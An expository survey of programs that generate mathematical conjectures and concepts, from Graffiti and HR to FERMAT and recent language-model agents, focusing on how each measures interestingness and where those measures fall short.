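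With sums of invariants allowed, the program reduced 4,214 inequalities to 115. DeLaVina set aside the known and trivial ones and sent the remaining 92 to Fajtlowicz, who picked out five within half an hour. He had always made such a selection before publishing. He said he did not announce more of Graffiti's conjectures because he could not "estimate their value" and did not want to circulate trivial truths.

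Even if a conjecture held for every stored graph, this was weak evidence that it was true. In a test on graphs without triangles, DeLaVina filtered 1,574 inequalities down to 61 and checked these on about 22,500 small graphs, which refuted 42. Another ten were trivial or easy to prove. A graduate student had disproved one of the remaining nine in 1988. Others had run similar checks on the published conjectures, and *A Computational Attack on the Conjectures of Graffiti* describes testing over 200 of them on all graphs with up to ten vertices.

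Graffiti's published conjectures had a large effect. Colton and colleagues counted over 60 papers about them in 2000, and DeLaVina counted about eighty by 2004, some by leading mathematicians such as Paul Erdős and László Lovász. Most of these papers concern conjectures from the program's 1980s version, which did not have the Dalmatian heuristic, so that heuristic doesn't deserve the credit for them. The 1980s conjectures had passed the older filters and then Fajtlowicz's own judgment.

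### Graffiti's descendants

DeLaVina wrote Graffiti.pc, a successor to Graffiti, in 2000 and 2001, and mathematicians are still working on its conjectures. *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proves conjectures 141, 142 and 143.

TxGraffiti, which Randy Davila began about ten years ago, uses linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, rather than enumerating formulas. It fits the tightest bounds it can to a table of graphs and their invariants, then ranks them by touch number, the number of stored graphs for which the two sides are equal. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) lists nine TxGraffiti conjectures that mathematicians later proved for particular classes of graph. It also presents four that were open at the time, which people chose from hundreds for their appeal, sharpness and resistance to proof. The program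 has no measure of resistance to proof.

The oldest of the four conjectures dates from 2016. It states that in a connected graph with at least two vertices, the independence number is at least (a + R)/Δ. Here R is the residue, Δ is the largest degree, and a is the annihilation number, the largest number of vertices whose degrees add up to no more than the number of edges. For the triangle, star and six-cycle, this bound is 1, 2 and 2.5, while the larger of the radius and the residue is already 1, 3 and 3. The Dalmatian heuristic would therefore reject the conjecture on those graphs, though people failed to settle it for nine years. TxGraffiti produced it in an early session, when touch number was the program's only criterion.

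The method works on any table of objects and numbers. *SCALAR* (2026) applies TxGraffiti to quantum circuits, with one row for each circuit. People still decide which results matter. In *The Zombie Damage Number of a Graph* (2026), a successor called Theo-Conjecture proposed relations, but the author selected the problems and assessed their significance.

*AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) added much stricter checks to Graffiti3, a recent version of Graffiti. The system tests each candidate on 348,207 graphs and then searches for further counterexamples. It also compares candidates with 559 known relations and rejects any that follow from a weighted average of known bounds. This tests novelty against known results, whereas the Dalmatian heuristic compares a conjecture only with the program's own list. AutoGraphForge's checks left 6,522 conjectures.

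Pastorek then had a script classify the 100 survivors with the highest touch numbers. It labelled 49 as rediscoveries, two as consequences of stronger survivors and one as having an unnecessary condition. It labelled the other 48 "promising", which meant only that nothing showed them to be trivial or false. The paper says elsewhere that the filter recognised just 33 rediscoveries among all the survivors, so it may have changed between the two counts. The ranking makes a large number of rediscoveries likely, because a classical identity holds with equality on every graph it covers and so gets the highest possible touch number.

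Some dull statements also passed as new. One was that a graph whose radius is at most k is connected, which is true by definition because the program defines a radius only for connected graphs. Two of the better statements that passed compare the annihilation number with the edge-cover number, which is the smallest number of edges that together touch every vertex. The edge-cover number is at most the annihilation number if the vertices split into two sets with edges only between them. The inequality is reversed if all vertices have the same degree. Pastorek proved both statements in a few lines from classical results and does not call either a deep theorem.

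### How HR forms concepts

Graffiti and its successors mostly take their concepts from people. HR makes its own. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, describe a version with eight production rules. HR stores each concept as a table of examples, and each rule turns one or two tables into a new one:

| Rule | What it does to the table |
|---|---|
| Exists | Removes columns |
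| Match | Keeps rows in which certain columns are equal |
| Forall | Keeps cases in which every possible element appears |
| Negate | Lists the rows that are missing |
| Conjunct | Keeps rows of one table that also match a row of another |
| Size | Counts rows |
| Split | Keeps rows that contain a particular number |
| Compose | Replaces the entries in a column by a function of them |

*Semi-Automated Design Space Exploration for Formal Modelling* (2016) shows the tables for the two-step route from divisors to prime numbers. HR starts with the pairs of numbers in which the second divides the first: (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 1), (3, 3) and so on. The size rule counts each number's divisors (1 has one, 2 and 3 have two, and 4 has three), and the split rule keeps the numbers with exactly two. HR compares the new table with its earlier ones, finds that none of these numbers is a square, and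 conjectures that no prime is a square.

HR can also start from axioms alone, such as the three that define a group, which is a set with an operation like adding hours on a clock face. HR passes the axioms to MACE, a program that searches for small examples, and gets back the simplest group, which has one element. It then builds concepts from that group's table. If two concepts have identical tables, HR conjectures that they are equivalent and sends the statement to Otter, a theorem prover, usually with a limit of ten seconds for each part of the proof. For instance, HR conjectured that the elements for which a ∗ a = a are exactly the identity elements, and Otter proved it.

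Because HR has so few examples, many of its conjectures are false. It soon proposes that a ∗ b always equals b ∗ a. Otter cannot prove this, so HR uses MACE to search for a counterexample, and MACE finds a group with six elements. HR adds the group to its examples and recalculates all its tables. Every group added after the first therefore refuted a conjecture, as did most of Graffiti's stored graphs.

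### HR's measures and how prime numbers score

A single concept can lead to about 20 new ones in HR, and any two can combine into another. To decide which to build on, HR scores its concepts, usually after every ten new ones. Its makers described the measures mostly in words. As formulas, the main ones are:

- Applicability = (stored objects that the concept covers) / (all stored objects)
- Parsimony = 1 / (size of the concept's table)
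- Complexity = 1 / (production-rule steps used to build it), so a high score means a simple concept
- Novelty = 1 / (number of concepts that sort the stored objects into the same classes)

HR rescales each measure to lie between 0 and 1, then adds them up with weights that the user chooses:

Score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

As an illustration, take the integers from 1 to 10, give the four measures equal weights of ¼, and assume that no other concept sorts the integers in the same way. The reciprocals already lie between 0 and 1, so they need no rescaling. Primes cover four of the ten integers, have a table with four rows and took two steps to build. Their score is ¼ × (0.4 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.54. The split rule produces similar concepts for other numbers of divisors:

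| Concept | Examples | Applicability | Parsimony | Complexity | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One divisor | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | **0.65** |
| Two divisors (primes) | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | **0.54** |
| Three divisors | 4, 9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | **0.55** |
| Four divisors | 6, 8, 10 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | **0.53** |

The concept of having exactly one divisor, which describes only the number 1, ranks first. It scores well on parsimony because its table has a single row. A user could rank the primes above it by giving applicability more than 2.5 times the weight of parsimony, or more than four times the weight if the integers run up to 100. The weights can therefore decide the result, so an evaluator needs to know who set them and whether anyone changed them after seeing the output. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*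 (2025) later found that guiding a search by novelty worked about as badly as choosing at random.

HR also judges concepts by the theorems about them, which makes up for some of these weaknesses. It scores a conjecture that two definitions are equivalent in two ways:

- Surprisingness = the number of concepts used to build one of the definitions but not both
- Difficulty = the average length of Otter's proofs of its parts

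HR combines the two in another weighted sum, and a concept's score rises or falls with the average score of the conjectures in which it appears. A conjecture scores zero for difficulty if neither Otter nor MACE can settle it, so Goldbach's conjecture would count against the concept of a prime number. Colton and colleagues acknowledged that such unsettled conjectures were probably the hardest and most interesting, but they accepted the penalty because HR had few ways of investigating open problems.

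If the user has a particular task in mind, HR can measure how well each concept performs it. The user supplies a correct classification of the stored objects. One measure, invariance, is the share of pairs that belong together and that the concept puts together. Another, discrimination, is the share of pairs that belong apart and that it separates. Asked to tell apart all groups with up to six elements, HR found this function, which surprised its makers:

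f(G) = the number of triples (a, b, c) in G with a ∗ b = c and b ∗ c = a

There are eight such groups, and the function gives them the values 1, 4, 3, 8, 16, 5, 12 and 18, so it scores perfectly on both measures. But it gives 40 for two different groups with eight elements, the symmetries of a square and the quaternion group, so a perfect score on the task doesn't show whether the function can tell larger groups apart.

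HR also produced number sequences that were missing from the standard encyclopedia. Its makers believed most of them were new, but one, the refactorable numbers, had already been defined in 1990. They also chose 20 definitions from a group theory textbook and found that HR had reinvented nine. This shows that HR's rules can produce standard concepts, but it doesn't show how many dull ones they also produced.

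### Six grounds for interest

Colton and colleagues compared five programs, including AM, Graffiti and HR, and identified six criteria that programs use to judge whether a concept or conjecture is interesting. Each criterion is reasonable, but dull concepts or conjectures can satisfy any of them. The examples below assume a program that stores the integers from 1 to 100.

| Ground | What the program checks | A dull candidate that passes |
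|---|---|---|
| Empirical plausibility | No stored example refutes the conjecture | "Every number has fewer than 13 divisors" (false for 120, which has 16) |
| Novelty | The program has not already made it or something equivalent | Numbers with exactly nine divisors (36 and 100) |
| Surprise | The two sides of a conjecture have little in common, or a concept has a property that its parents lack | "A number has exactly one divisor if and only if it equals its own square" (true only of 1) |
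| Applicability | It covers many of the stored objects | Numbers other than 57 |
| Complexity | It has a short, understandable definition | Numbers with exactly one divisor |
| Relevance to a task | It helps with something the user asked for, or concerns a concept the user chose | "Twice a prime is even", for a user who asked about primes |

Two programs can also score the same property in opposite ways. Colton and colleagues give the example of even prime numbers. One program might rate this concept as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only one, while another might reject it for having a single example. HR's parsimony measure favours concepts with few examples, whereas AM marked them down. An evaluator who learns that a system uses applicability therefore also has to check whether a high value raises or lowers the score.

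Surprise is probably the hardest of the six to compute. The mathematician John Conway said that a good conjecture "should be outrageous". HR measures surprise by counting the differences between two definitions, but this count is only loosely related to whether a mathematician would be surprised that the definitions agree.

All six grounds face the problem that programs must judge a candidate at once, while mathematicians can wait. Colton and colleagues observe that Fermat's last theorem could easily have ended up in the appendix of a number theory textbook if it had not been so hard to prove. They distinguish immediate measures, which a program calculates once, from evolving ones, which it updates. HR's novelty measure evolves, since a concept becomes less novel when later concepts sort the same objects in the same way. Updating helps, but it uses only new information from the program's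 own theory, so HR's measures cannot reflect a concept's later usefulness in another field.

A selection rule may also be hard to spot when it is built into how a program generates candidates. HR's complexity measure began as a filter on the output, but Colton later used it to direct the search and then to limit what HR could construct. Someone who examined only the final filter would miss the preference for simple concepts, although it had shaped every candidate. Similarly, Fajtlowicz did much of Graffiti's selecting in advance by restricting its conjectures to inequalities. Colton and colleagues attribute part of Graffiti's success to the difficulty and importance of conjectures of this type.

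### Conjecturing with given concepts and forming new ones

Graffiti rejects a conjecture that fails any one of its filters, however well it does on the others. HR adds its measures together, so a very high score on one can outweigh poor scores on the others, as with the number 1. But rejecting candidates for a single failure can discard good ones, as the example of average distance showed, and HR at least lets a user correct a bad preference by changing the weights instead of rewriting the program.

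The origin of the concepts matters more when judging a claim of invention. Fajtlowicz himself introduced the residue and, in 1987, the harmonic index, which adds up 2/(d + d′) over all edges, where d and d′ are the degrees of an edge's two ends. Davila and colleagues report that the harmonic index later proved relevant in chemistry. Graffiti's conjectures may have helped to show that these invariants were worth studying, but a person defined them. The eighty papers are therefore evidence that the program, together with its maker's selection, produced good conjectures, but not that it formed good concepts. HR's record is much smaller, but HR made the definitions in it by applying its own rules to the starting concepts.

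The one exception on Graffiti's side was Whatever, a version Fajtlowicz wrote in 1990. It defined new classes of graphs by looking for pairs of formulas that were equal on a certain share of the stored graphs. One class it found consists of the graphs whose smallest eigenvalue (a number computed from the table of which vertices share an edge) occurs only once. DeLaVina recalls many discussions about what made such a class interesting. But Whatever produced even more conjectures than the previous version, which had already made too many, and Fajtlowicz soon moved on to the Dalmatian heuristic.

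## Measures based on compression, proof difficulty and learning

HR's makers chose its measures one at a time and left users to set the weights. Later researchers looked for measures with a better foundation. Some based them on a theory of what definitions are for, or on the difficulty of proofs. Others had a program search for a measure, or asked a language model.

### Compression

A definition takes up space, but it saves space wherever it replaces a longer phrase. Suppose that a definition D turns the proofs p₁, …, pₙ into shorter proofs q₁, …, qₙ. Writing |x| for the length of x, the definition earns its place if

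|D| + |q₁| + … + |qₙ| < |p₁| + … + |pₙ|

For example, "an integer greater than 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself" has 13 words and "a prime" has two, so each use of the shorter phrase saves 11 words. The definition ("A prime is an integer greater than 1…") adds 16. Defining the term therefore makes a text five words longer if it mentions primes once, six words shorter if it mentions them twice, and 1,084 words shorter if it mentions them a hundred times.

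*What makes a theorem interesting?* uses a similar formula for theorems. If u proofs use a theorem, then

Gain = max(u − 1, 0) × |proof| − |statement|

If five other proofs use a theorem with a 20-symbol statement and a 200-symbol proof, the theorem has a gain of 4 × 200 − 20 = 780. Without it, each of the five would have to repeat the 200 symbols.

Padding raises this score. A pointless detour that doubles the length of the proof raises the gain from 780 to 1,580, although the theorem is the same. Using the shortest possible proofs would prevent this, but finding them is rarely practical. Adding 45 corollaries that merely apply the theorem to particular numbers raises the gain even more, from 780 to 9,780. The score also depends on later use, and a concept that a program has only just formed has not been used yet.

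The idea that compression matters comes from learning theory. Bengio and Malkin explain in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) that a learner that describes its data in fewer bits will provably generalise better to new data. Scientific theories compress observations, but pure mathematics seems to have no observations to compress. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Bengio and Malkin instead look for short descriptions that are close to many provable statements. For example, adding a few words to the definition of a prime can produce many different theorems.

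Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding progress in compression. On his account, something is interesting to a learner if studying it helps the learner compress its past experience:

Interest = (bits needed before studying it) − (bits needed afterwards)

A page of random digits scores zero on this measure because study cannot shorten its description. A multiplication table also scores zero for someone who already knows how to multiply. The score therefore depends on the learner and does not show whether anyone else would be interested. A program could also inflate its reward by recording its results in a needlessly long notation and then abbreviating it.

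### Compression in Mathlib

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured compression in Mathlib, the main shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean. They argue that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of everything provable, and that it differs from the rest in how much nested definitions can shorten it. Their simplest example is place notation. Writing 3,482 as a row of strokes takes 3,482 symbols, but names for ten, a hundred and a thousand reduce this to 17: three thousands, four hundreds, eight tens and two units.

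The study compared two lengths for roughly 460,000 items in the library. The wrapped length is the number of tokens in an item as people wrote it. The unwrapped length is the number of symbols after repeatedly replacing references with what they stand for, until only primitive symbols remain. The median wrapped length stayed at about 50 to 120 tokens no matter how many layers of earlier material an item built on. The unwrapped length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest item unwrapped to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

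Most provable statements probably do not compress like this. For example, it is easy to write down the statement that a large formula in true-or-false variables has no solution. But researchers believe that for a typical formula of this kind, the shortest proof amounts to trying every combination of values, and that no definition can shorten it.

The paper proposes two scores for an item with statement S and body B, where the body is a proof or a defining expression:

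T₀ = (unwrapped length of S and B) / (wrapped length of S and B)

I₀ = (wrapped length of B) / (wrapped length of S)

T₀ is high for items that rely heavily on earlier definitions, including trivial remarks about elaborate objects. For example, one item in Mathlib states that zero is infinitesimal, meaning its absolute value is smaller than every positive real number. It has eight tokens and unwraps to 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols, so its T₀ is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that such special cases contribute little compression of their own, and that T₀ could bias a program towards abstraction for its own sake.

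They therefore suggest a further score modelled on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. An imaginary reader moves through the library, usually going from an item to one that it uses. Occasionally the reader jumps to a random item, favouring those with a high T₀ or I₀. An item's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. If nothing else uses a remark, the reader can reach it only by jumping. Nobody has yet systematically compared these scores with human judgments of interest.

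The scores are also hard to apply to new concepts. They are calculated from the library's existing definitions, but a program that forms concepts has to try new ones, and searching for the definitions that compress best takes a lot of computation. Aksenov and colleagues found little compression when they counted only definition-like items as abbreviations and excluded theorems, so definitions alone cannot explain most of the effect they measured.

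Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) gives criteria for a discovery program. One of them, as described in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, is that the program should justify the results it selects, for instance by how much they shorten the proofs of other results. Unlike T₀, which measures how much an item benefits from earlier material, this criterion measures how much the item benefits later material. The remark about zero would probably fail this criterion.

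Asvin G. objects that compression doesn't account for the new questions a concept lets people ask. The formula for definitions compares existing proofs before and after a definition is added, so a question that nobody had asked doesn't affect the result. For example, once people had defined the degree of a vertex, they could ask whether a graph can have exactly one vertex of odd degree. (It cannot, because the degrees add up to twice the number of edges.) The question was worth asking even though it didn't shorten any earlier proof.

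A defender of compression can reply that a concept shortens proofs later, when people use it to prove new theorems. Aksenov and colleagues also describe compression as the reverse side of expansion, since a good abbreviation brings longer expressions within reach. But then existing proofs are not enough to judge a new concept. *What makes a theorem interesting?* supports the objection on this point, because it found that a definition's later use predicts whether Mathlib's contributors list it as a main definition better than its form does.

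### The ratio of proof length to statement length

I₀, the second of the two scores, is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement, so short statements with long proofs score high. A ten-token statement scores 30 if its proof has 300 tokens and 2 if its proof has 20. Fermat's last theorem would score extremely high. *What makes a theorem interesting?* reports that Patel and colleagues (2026) also select theorems by this ratio, and that they checked it against how much each theorem compresses the library.

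A badly written proof also raises the ratio of proof length to statement length. For a ten-token statement, 300 tokens of detours would double the score from 30 to 60. The ratio therefore depends on who or what wrote the proof. *DreamProver* (2026) lists proof lengths for several AI provers on the same set of inequality problems, including 15.8 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 118.6 for Hilbert, which runs on GPT-5.3-Codex. The gap may partly reflect that the provers solved different problems from the set, but it is large enough to reorder any ranking that mixes proofs from both.

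Even the shortest proofs of some dull statements are long. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. This statement is short even if k is 10¹⁰⁰, but Pavel Pudlák showed that, in a sufficiently rich and consistent system, the length of any proof of it grows at least in proportion to the square root of k, which here is 10⁵⁰. Each new value of k gives another such theorem, so a program could generate an unlimited number of them. The typical unsolvable formulas described earlier also provide unlimited examples. Conversely, the theorem that there are infinitely many primes is interesting but scores poorly because Euclid's proof takes only a few lines.

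A more basic problem with using the ratio to judge concepts is that a good concept shortens proofs, which lowers the ratio for the theorems it helps to prove. For example, resolution proofs that dominoes cannot cover a large mutilated chessboard are exponentially long, so the statement scores very highly for a program limited to resolution. With the concept of colour, the proof takes a few lines, so a program that ranked statements by this ratio would rank this one much lower just after someone had found the right concept for it.

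### Statements that a prover can only just prove

Another measure of difficulty is how often a prover succeeds. Minimo (Poesia and colleagues, 2024) and STP (Dong and Ma, 2025) alternate between proposing statements and trying to prove them, and *What makes a theorem interesting?* reports that both favour statements the current prover can barely prove. If a prover makes 32 attempts at each statement, one or two successes are ideal, because the prover has little to learn from a statement it proves every time and no proof to learn from when every attempt fails.

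This is a sensible way to choose exercises, but the score depends on the prover as much as on the statement. As the prover improves, statements that once scored well become trivial. Like HR's measure of difficulty, the score also gives no credit to a famous open problem that no attempt settles.

A system can easily raise the score by making statements arbitrarily complicated. For example, it could use "and" to join five unrelated statements, each of which the prover proves half the time. If the attempts are independent, the prover succeeds on the combined statement about once in 32 attempts. That is exactly the difficulty the rule rewards most, even though the combined statement adds nothing to the five separate ones.

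*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) gives a mathematical model of this kind of training, in which the conjecturer steps from a known theorem to a neighbouring one in a network of theorems. Under one assumption about the network, the prover's knowledge grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Where the assumption fails, the paper proposes that the conjecturer also maximise a measure of diversity. Because each step starts from a single theorem, the model does not easily cover a conjecturer that combines "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" into "X implies Z".

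Minimo is also limited to the definitions it starts with. It can therefore provide evidence about choosing conjectures, but not about forming concepts.

### How FERMAT builds a theory

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, introduces FERMAT, which does form concepts. FERMAT is an environment for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. It generalises HR, but the researchers wanted a program to find the measure of interestingness rather than write one by hand themselves.

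FERMAT's state is a graph of everything found so far. Its nodes are definitions, conjectures and theorems, and its arrows show which items were used to build which others. For each item, FERMAT keeps a formal definition, a list of the steps that built it, known examples and non-examples, and a Python function that tests new cases. The function returns true, false or unknown. It returns unknown if, for instance, the answer would require checking infinitely many numbers.

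An action adds a definition, adds a conjecture, or tries to prove or disprove one. There are nine rules for making definitions, six of which share their names with rules in HR, and four for making conjectures. The examples here come from elementary arithmetic:

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Definitions** | | |
| Exists | Requires some value to exist | "x divides y", from "x × z = y" |
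| Specialize | Fixes one variable | Doubling, from multiplication |
| Compose | Applies one definition to the result of another | (n + 1)², from squaring and adding 1 |
| MapIterate | Repeats an operation | Addition, from repeatedly adding 1 |
| ForAll | Requires a condition to hold for every value | "x divides every number" |
| Match | Makes variables equal | Squaring, from multiplication |
| Negate | Reverses a condition | "x does not divide y" |
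| Size | Counts the objects that meet a condition | The number of divisors of n |
| Constant | Makes an example into a constant | The number 2 |
| **Conjectures** | | |
| Implication | One definition implies another | Every multiple of 4 is even |
| Equivalence | Two definitions agree | A number is even exactly when its square is |
| Nonexistence | A definition has no examples | No prime is a square |
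| Exclusivity | A definition has only the listed examples | The only even prime is 2 |

These rules can build many concepts from very few. Repeatedly adding 1 gives addition, and repeated addition gives multiplication. The Exists rule then gives divisibility, and two more steps give the primes, as in HR.

In number theory, FERMAT translates each conjecture for Z3, an existing theorem prover. If Z3 refutes the conjecture, FERMAT marks it as false and stores a counterexample where possible. For finite fields, FERMAT uses a prover that its makers wrote themselves. (A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which division by anything except zero is possible. The experiments mostly used one with 27 elements.)

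### Evolving a measure of interestingness

In FERMAT, a measure of interestingness is a short Python program that takes an item and the current graph and returns a number. A fixed procedure uses these numbers to choose the next action. Each measure was tested by letting it guide many runs and counting how many items each run reached from a list of known mathematics. The list for number theory had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, ranging from simple properties of relations to Goldbach's conjecture. The list for the finite field had 67 items. A run earned one point for each listed item it reached and none for anything else it produced.

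EvoAbstract searches for a measure that earns as many points as possible:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best measures so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new measure guides 16 runs, and the points it earns decide whether it serves as a model for later ones.
3. Every eight rounds, the language model picks out useful subroutines from the best programs and adds them to a library that later programs can use.

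The search lasts 64 rounds and keeps four populations of programs. Without the third step, the search is essentially FunSearch, an earlier method for evolving programs with a language model.

The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run from each of three starting sets. Each figure for FunSearch and EvoAbstract is an average over four measures, the best from each of four searches.

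| Measure | Zero, adding 1 and equality | Basic arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR-style measures, equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 measures | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
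| GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | **10.23** | 22.41 | **11.34** |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | **23.98** | 9.82 |

EvoAbstract's measures found more than five times as many listed items as random choice when starting from basic arithmetic, and about twice as many when starting from the smallest set. In the second case, they found only 17% more than comprehensibility, a simple measure that favours items built in few steps. Evolution clearly helped, but the library of subroutines may not have. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch from only one starting set, and its lead of 1.57 items was small next to the standard deviation of 10.5 in its own results. On the other two sets it improved quickly and then stalled, which its developers attribute to the language model reusing the same subroutines.

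The HR-style baselines also differ from HR's own measures. FERMAT's printed formula for novelty is the share of items with the same examples, so, unlike HR's, it gives less novel concepts higher scores. If the code follows the formula, the poor result for novelty is weak evidence about HR's measure.

The evolved programs contain variants of the HR-style measures and some new components. One component compares the number of examples with the number of non-examples, and another counts the different rules used to build an item. If variety raises the score, a definition that uses many rules for no purpose will do well on that component. Some measures that performed well overall rated equality far too highly, which filled the graph with redundant or empty statements.

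The runs that began with the smallest starting set reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Those that began with basic arithmetic also reached powers and prime numbers. But by the time a run found the primes, the graph was so large that useful steps involving them were hard to pick out. The runs found few of the listed conjectures. In the finite field, they defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times, but never produced the conjecture that the result is always zero.

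The experiment's main limit is that its reward counts only the rediscovery of known mathematics. A valuable concept missing from the textbook adds no more to the reward than a useless one. The search therefore selects measures that help rediscover the items on one list, and the final scores use the same list. Even on that list, EvoAbstract's best average covers only about 13% of the 180 items. A fairer test would evolve the measure on part of the list and score it on the rest, or on a different branch of mathematics.

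### Language-model critics in conjecturing agents

Some recent systems leave the selection to a language-model judge, a language model that rates how interesting or significant a result is. The selection rule is then a prompt and the model that answers it. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) prints such a prompt. It asks the model to grade a conjecture from 1 to 3 on interest, ambition and need for new mechanisms. The lowest grade for interest means that few people would care, and the highest for new mechanisms means that the conjecture needs fundamentally new ideas. However, the decision to proceed, revise or stop depends on the model's objections to the conjecture, not on these grades. An evaluator would have to find out whether dullness counts as an objection.

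A language model's judgments of interest are also much harder to predict from its prompt than HR's scores are from its formulas. Anyone can calculate how HR would score the primes, but the language model has to be tested on examples. These should include dull statements in impressive terminology, because an agent that keeps revising its conjectures to satisfy a critic may learn to improve the wording instead of the mathematics.

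*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which critics play a larger role. Explorer agents develop a conjecture along with partial arguments for or against it, called mechanisms. Each mechanism has three parts: what it requires, what it establishes and what gap remains. In the chessboard puzzle, counting colours would be a mechanism. It requires that every domino cover one dark and one light square, and establishes that a covering can exist only if the two missing squares differ in colour. The gap is whether a covering always exists when they do.

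MECA's critics first reject proposals that merely restate a known result, follow directly from one or change a parameter superficially. Other critics check the conjecture and each mechanism, and send faulty ones back for revision. A final critic then tries to prove or refute the conjecture without seeing the earlier reasoning. MECA keeps a conjecture if its mechanisms make real progress but leave one to three precise gaps.

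Long and colleagues generated 100 conjectures, 92 from collections of papers and eight from broad open problems. They gave each one to an AI prover called QED for five hours:

| Outcome | Conjectures |
|---|---|
| Proved | 35 |
| Refuted | 11 |
| Unresolved because the proof was too hard | 44 |
| Unresolved because of missing assumptions | 6 |
| Unresolved because the statement was ambiguous | 2 |
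| Unresolved because it offered no clear way to begin | 2 |

This is good evidence that most of the conjectures were clear enough to work on, but not that they were interesting, since a prover can also work on a pointless statement for five hours without proving it.

A second test measured how well MECA could reconstruct the main results of 20 papers published after 2023. For each paper, MECA was given notes on seven earlier papers but not the paper itself. It scored 69 out of 100 for agreement with the real results, while a simpler system that drafted and revised conjectures scored 48. Matching what mathematicians chose to prove is a better sign that a system's output is interesting, but the underlying language models may have been trained on the target papers.

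MECA also cannot replace an existing concept with a new one, because it fixes the central mathematical object and the permitted assumptions before exploring, and later revisions may not change them. It can still sharpen a question about the existing concept.

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Moonshine*, present an agent that they say distils new concepts as well as conjectures. Their example starts from the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches and orients space near each point. If it is never zero, nearby points go to different places, but distant points may still go to the same one. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has a positive determinant everywhere, yet increasing y by 2π does not change the result. The Jacobian conjecture is that this cannot happen for certain polynomial maps.

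Moonshine asked the same question about a simple kind of neural network:

F(x) = Aσ(Bx + c)

Here x is a list of n numbers, A and B are matrices, c is a list of N constants, and σ applies the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) to each of the N hidden values. Moonshine conjectured that if the Jacobian determinant of F is positive everywhere, then F never sends two different inputs to the same output. Chen and Jiang call this the Neural Jacobian Conjecture.

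No such network has fewer than n hidden values, and the case N = n can be proved in a few lines. For N = n + 1, Moonshine found two different proofs, one with GPT-5.5-pro and one with DeepSeek-V4-pro. A third proof came from interactive work with ChatGPT. For larger N, the conjecture remained open. Chen and Jiang regard the proofs as preliminary evidence for the general statement, but the evidence is weak. All three proofs depend on the fact that, when N = n + 1, any two inputs with the same output correspond to points on a single line. With more hidden values, the line becomes a plane or something larger, and the argument no longer works.

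The conjecture applies an old question to a familiar kind of object. This may prove fruitful, but networks, Jacobian determinants and the property of never repeating an output were all established concepts.

It is also unclear how this conjecture was selected. *What makes a theorem interesting?* groups Moonshine with agents that use critics to assess research value, but Chen and Jiang describe no critic or other selection rule. They present one conjecture and do not say how many Moonshine generated. They have released the agent's code and research logs, so an evaluator could search those for any discarded conjectures and try to find out who or what rejected them.

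## Comparing the system with blind enumeration

Reading a selection rule shows what it rewards, but not how much it improves the output. To measure that, an evaluator switches the rule off, runs the production rules blindly, and counts the interesting concepts that still turn up. FERMAT has been compared with a random baseline, but by counting items from a textbook list rather than interesting concepts. For AM, people have had only indirect evidence of what a blind run would have found.

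### The density hypothesis

Dietterich's rival explanation was that AM succeeded because its operations for creating concepts "generated a space that was dense in interesting mathematical concepts". If so, the heuristics were unimportant, and a brute-force search would need "only polynomially" more computation.

If a guided search takes n steps, a polynomially longer one takes a fixed power of n, such as n². AM carried out about 200 tasks in an hour, so 200², or 40,000, tasks would have taken it about eight days. No computer could finish an exponentially longer search, such as one of 2²⁰⁰ tasks.

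Dietterich's evidence came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who developed a set of operators and applied them by brute force. The search produced addition, doubling, halving, subtraction, multiplication, squaring, square roots, exponentiation, division, logarithms and iterated exponentiation. It did not alter the internal code of the starting concepts, which counts against Lenat's explanation based on Lisp. But Dietterich lists only the successes. Eleven good operations would indicate a space dense with good operations if the search had produced 50 results in total, but not if it had produced 50,000. Shen also worked after AM, so he could have chosen operators that led to its known results.

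*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains when blind enumeration is feasible. If a program combines its starting concepts only once, the number of new definitions is polynomial in their number. For example, a rule that combines two concepts would turn AM's 115 starting concepts into at most 115² = 13,225 definitions, few enough to list. Once the program can also combine its new concepts, the number of definitions grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Blind enumeration can therefore compete only if the good concepts lie within a few rounds of the start.

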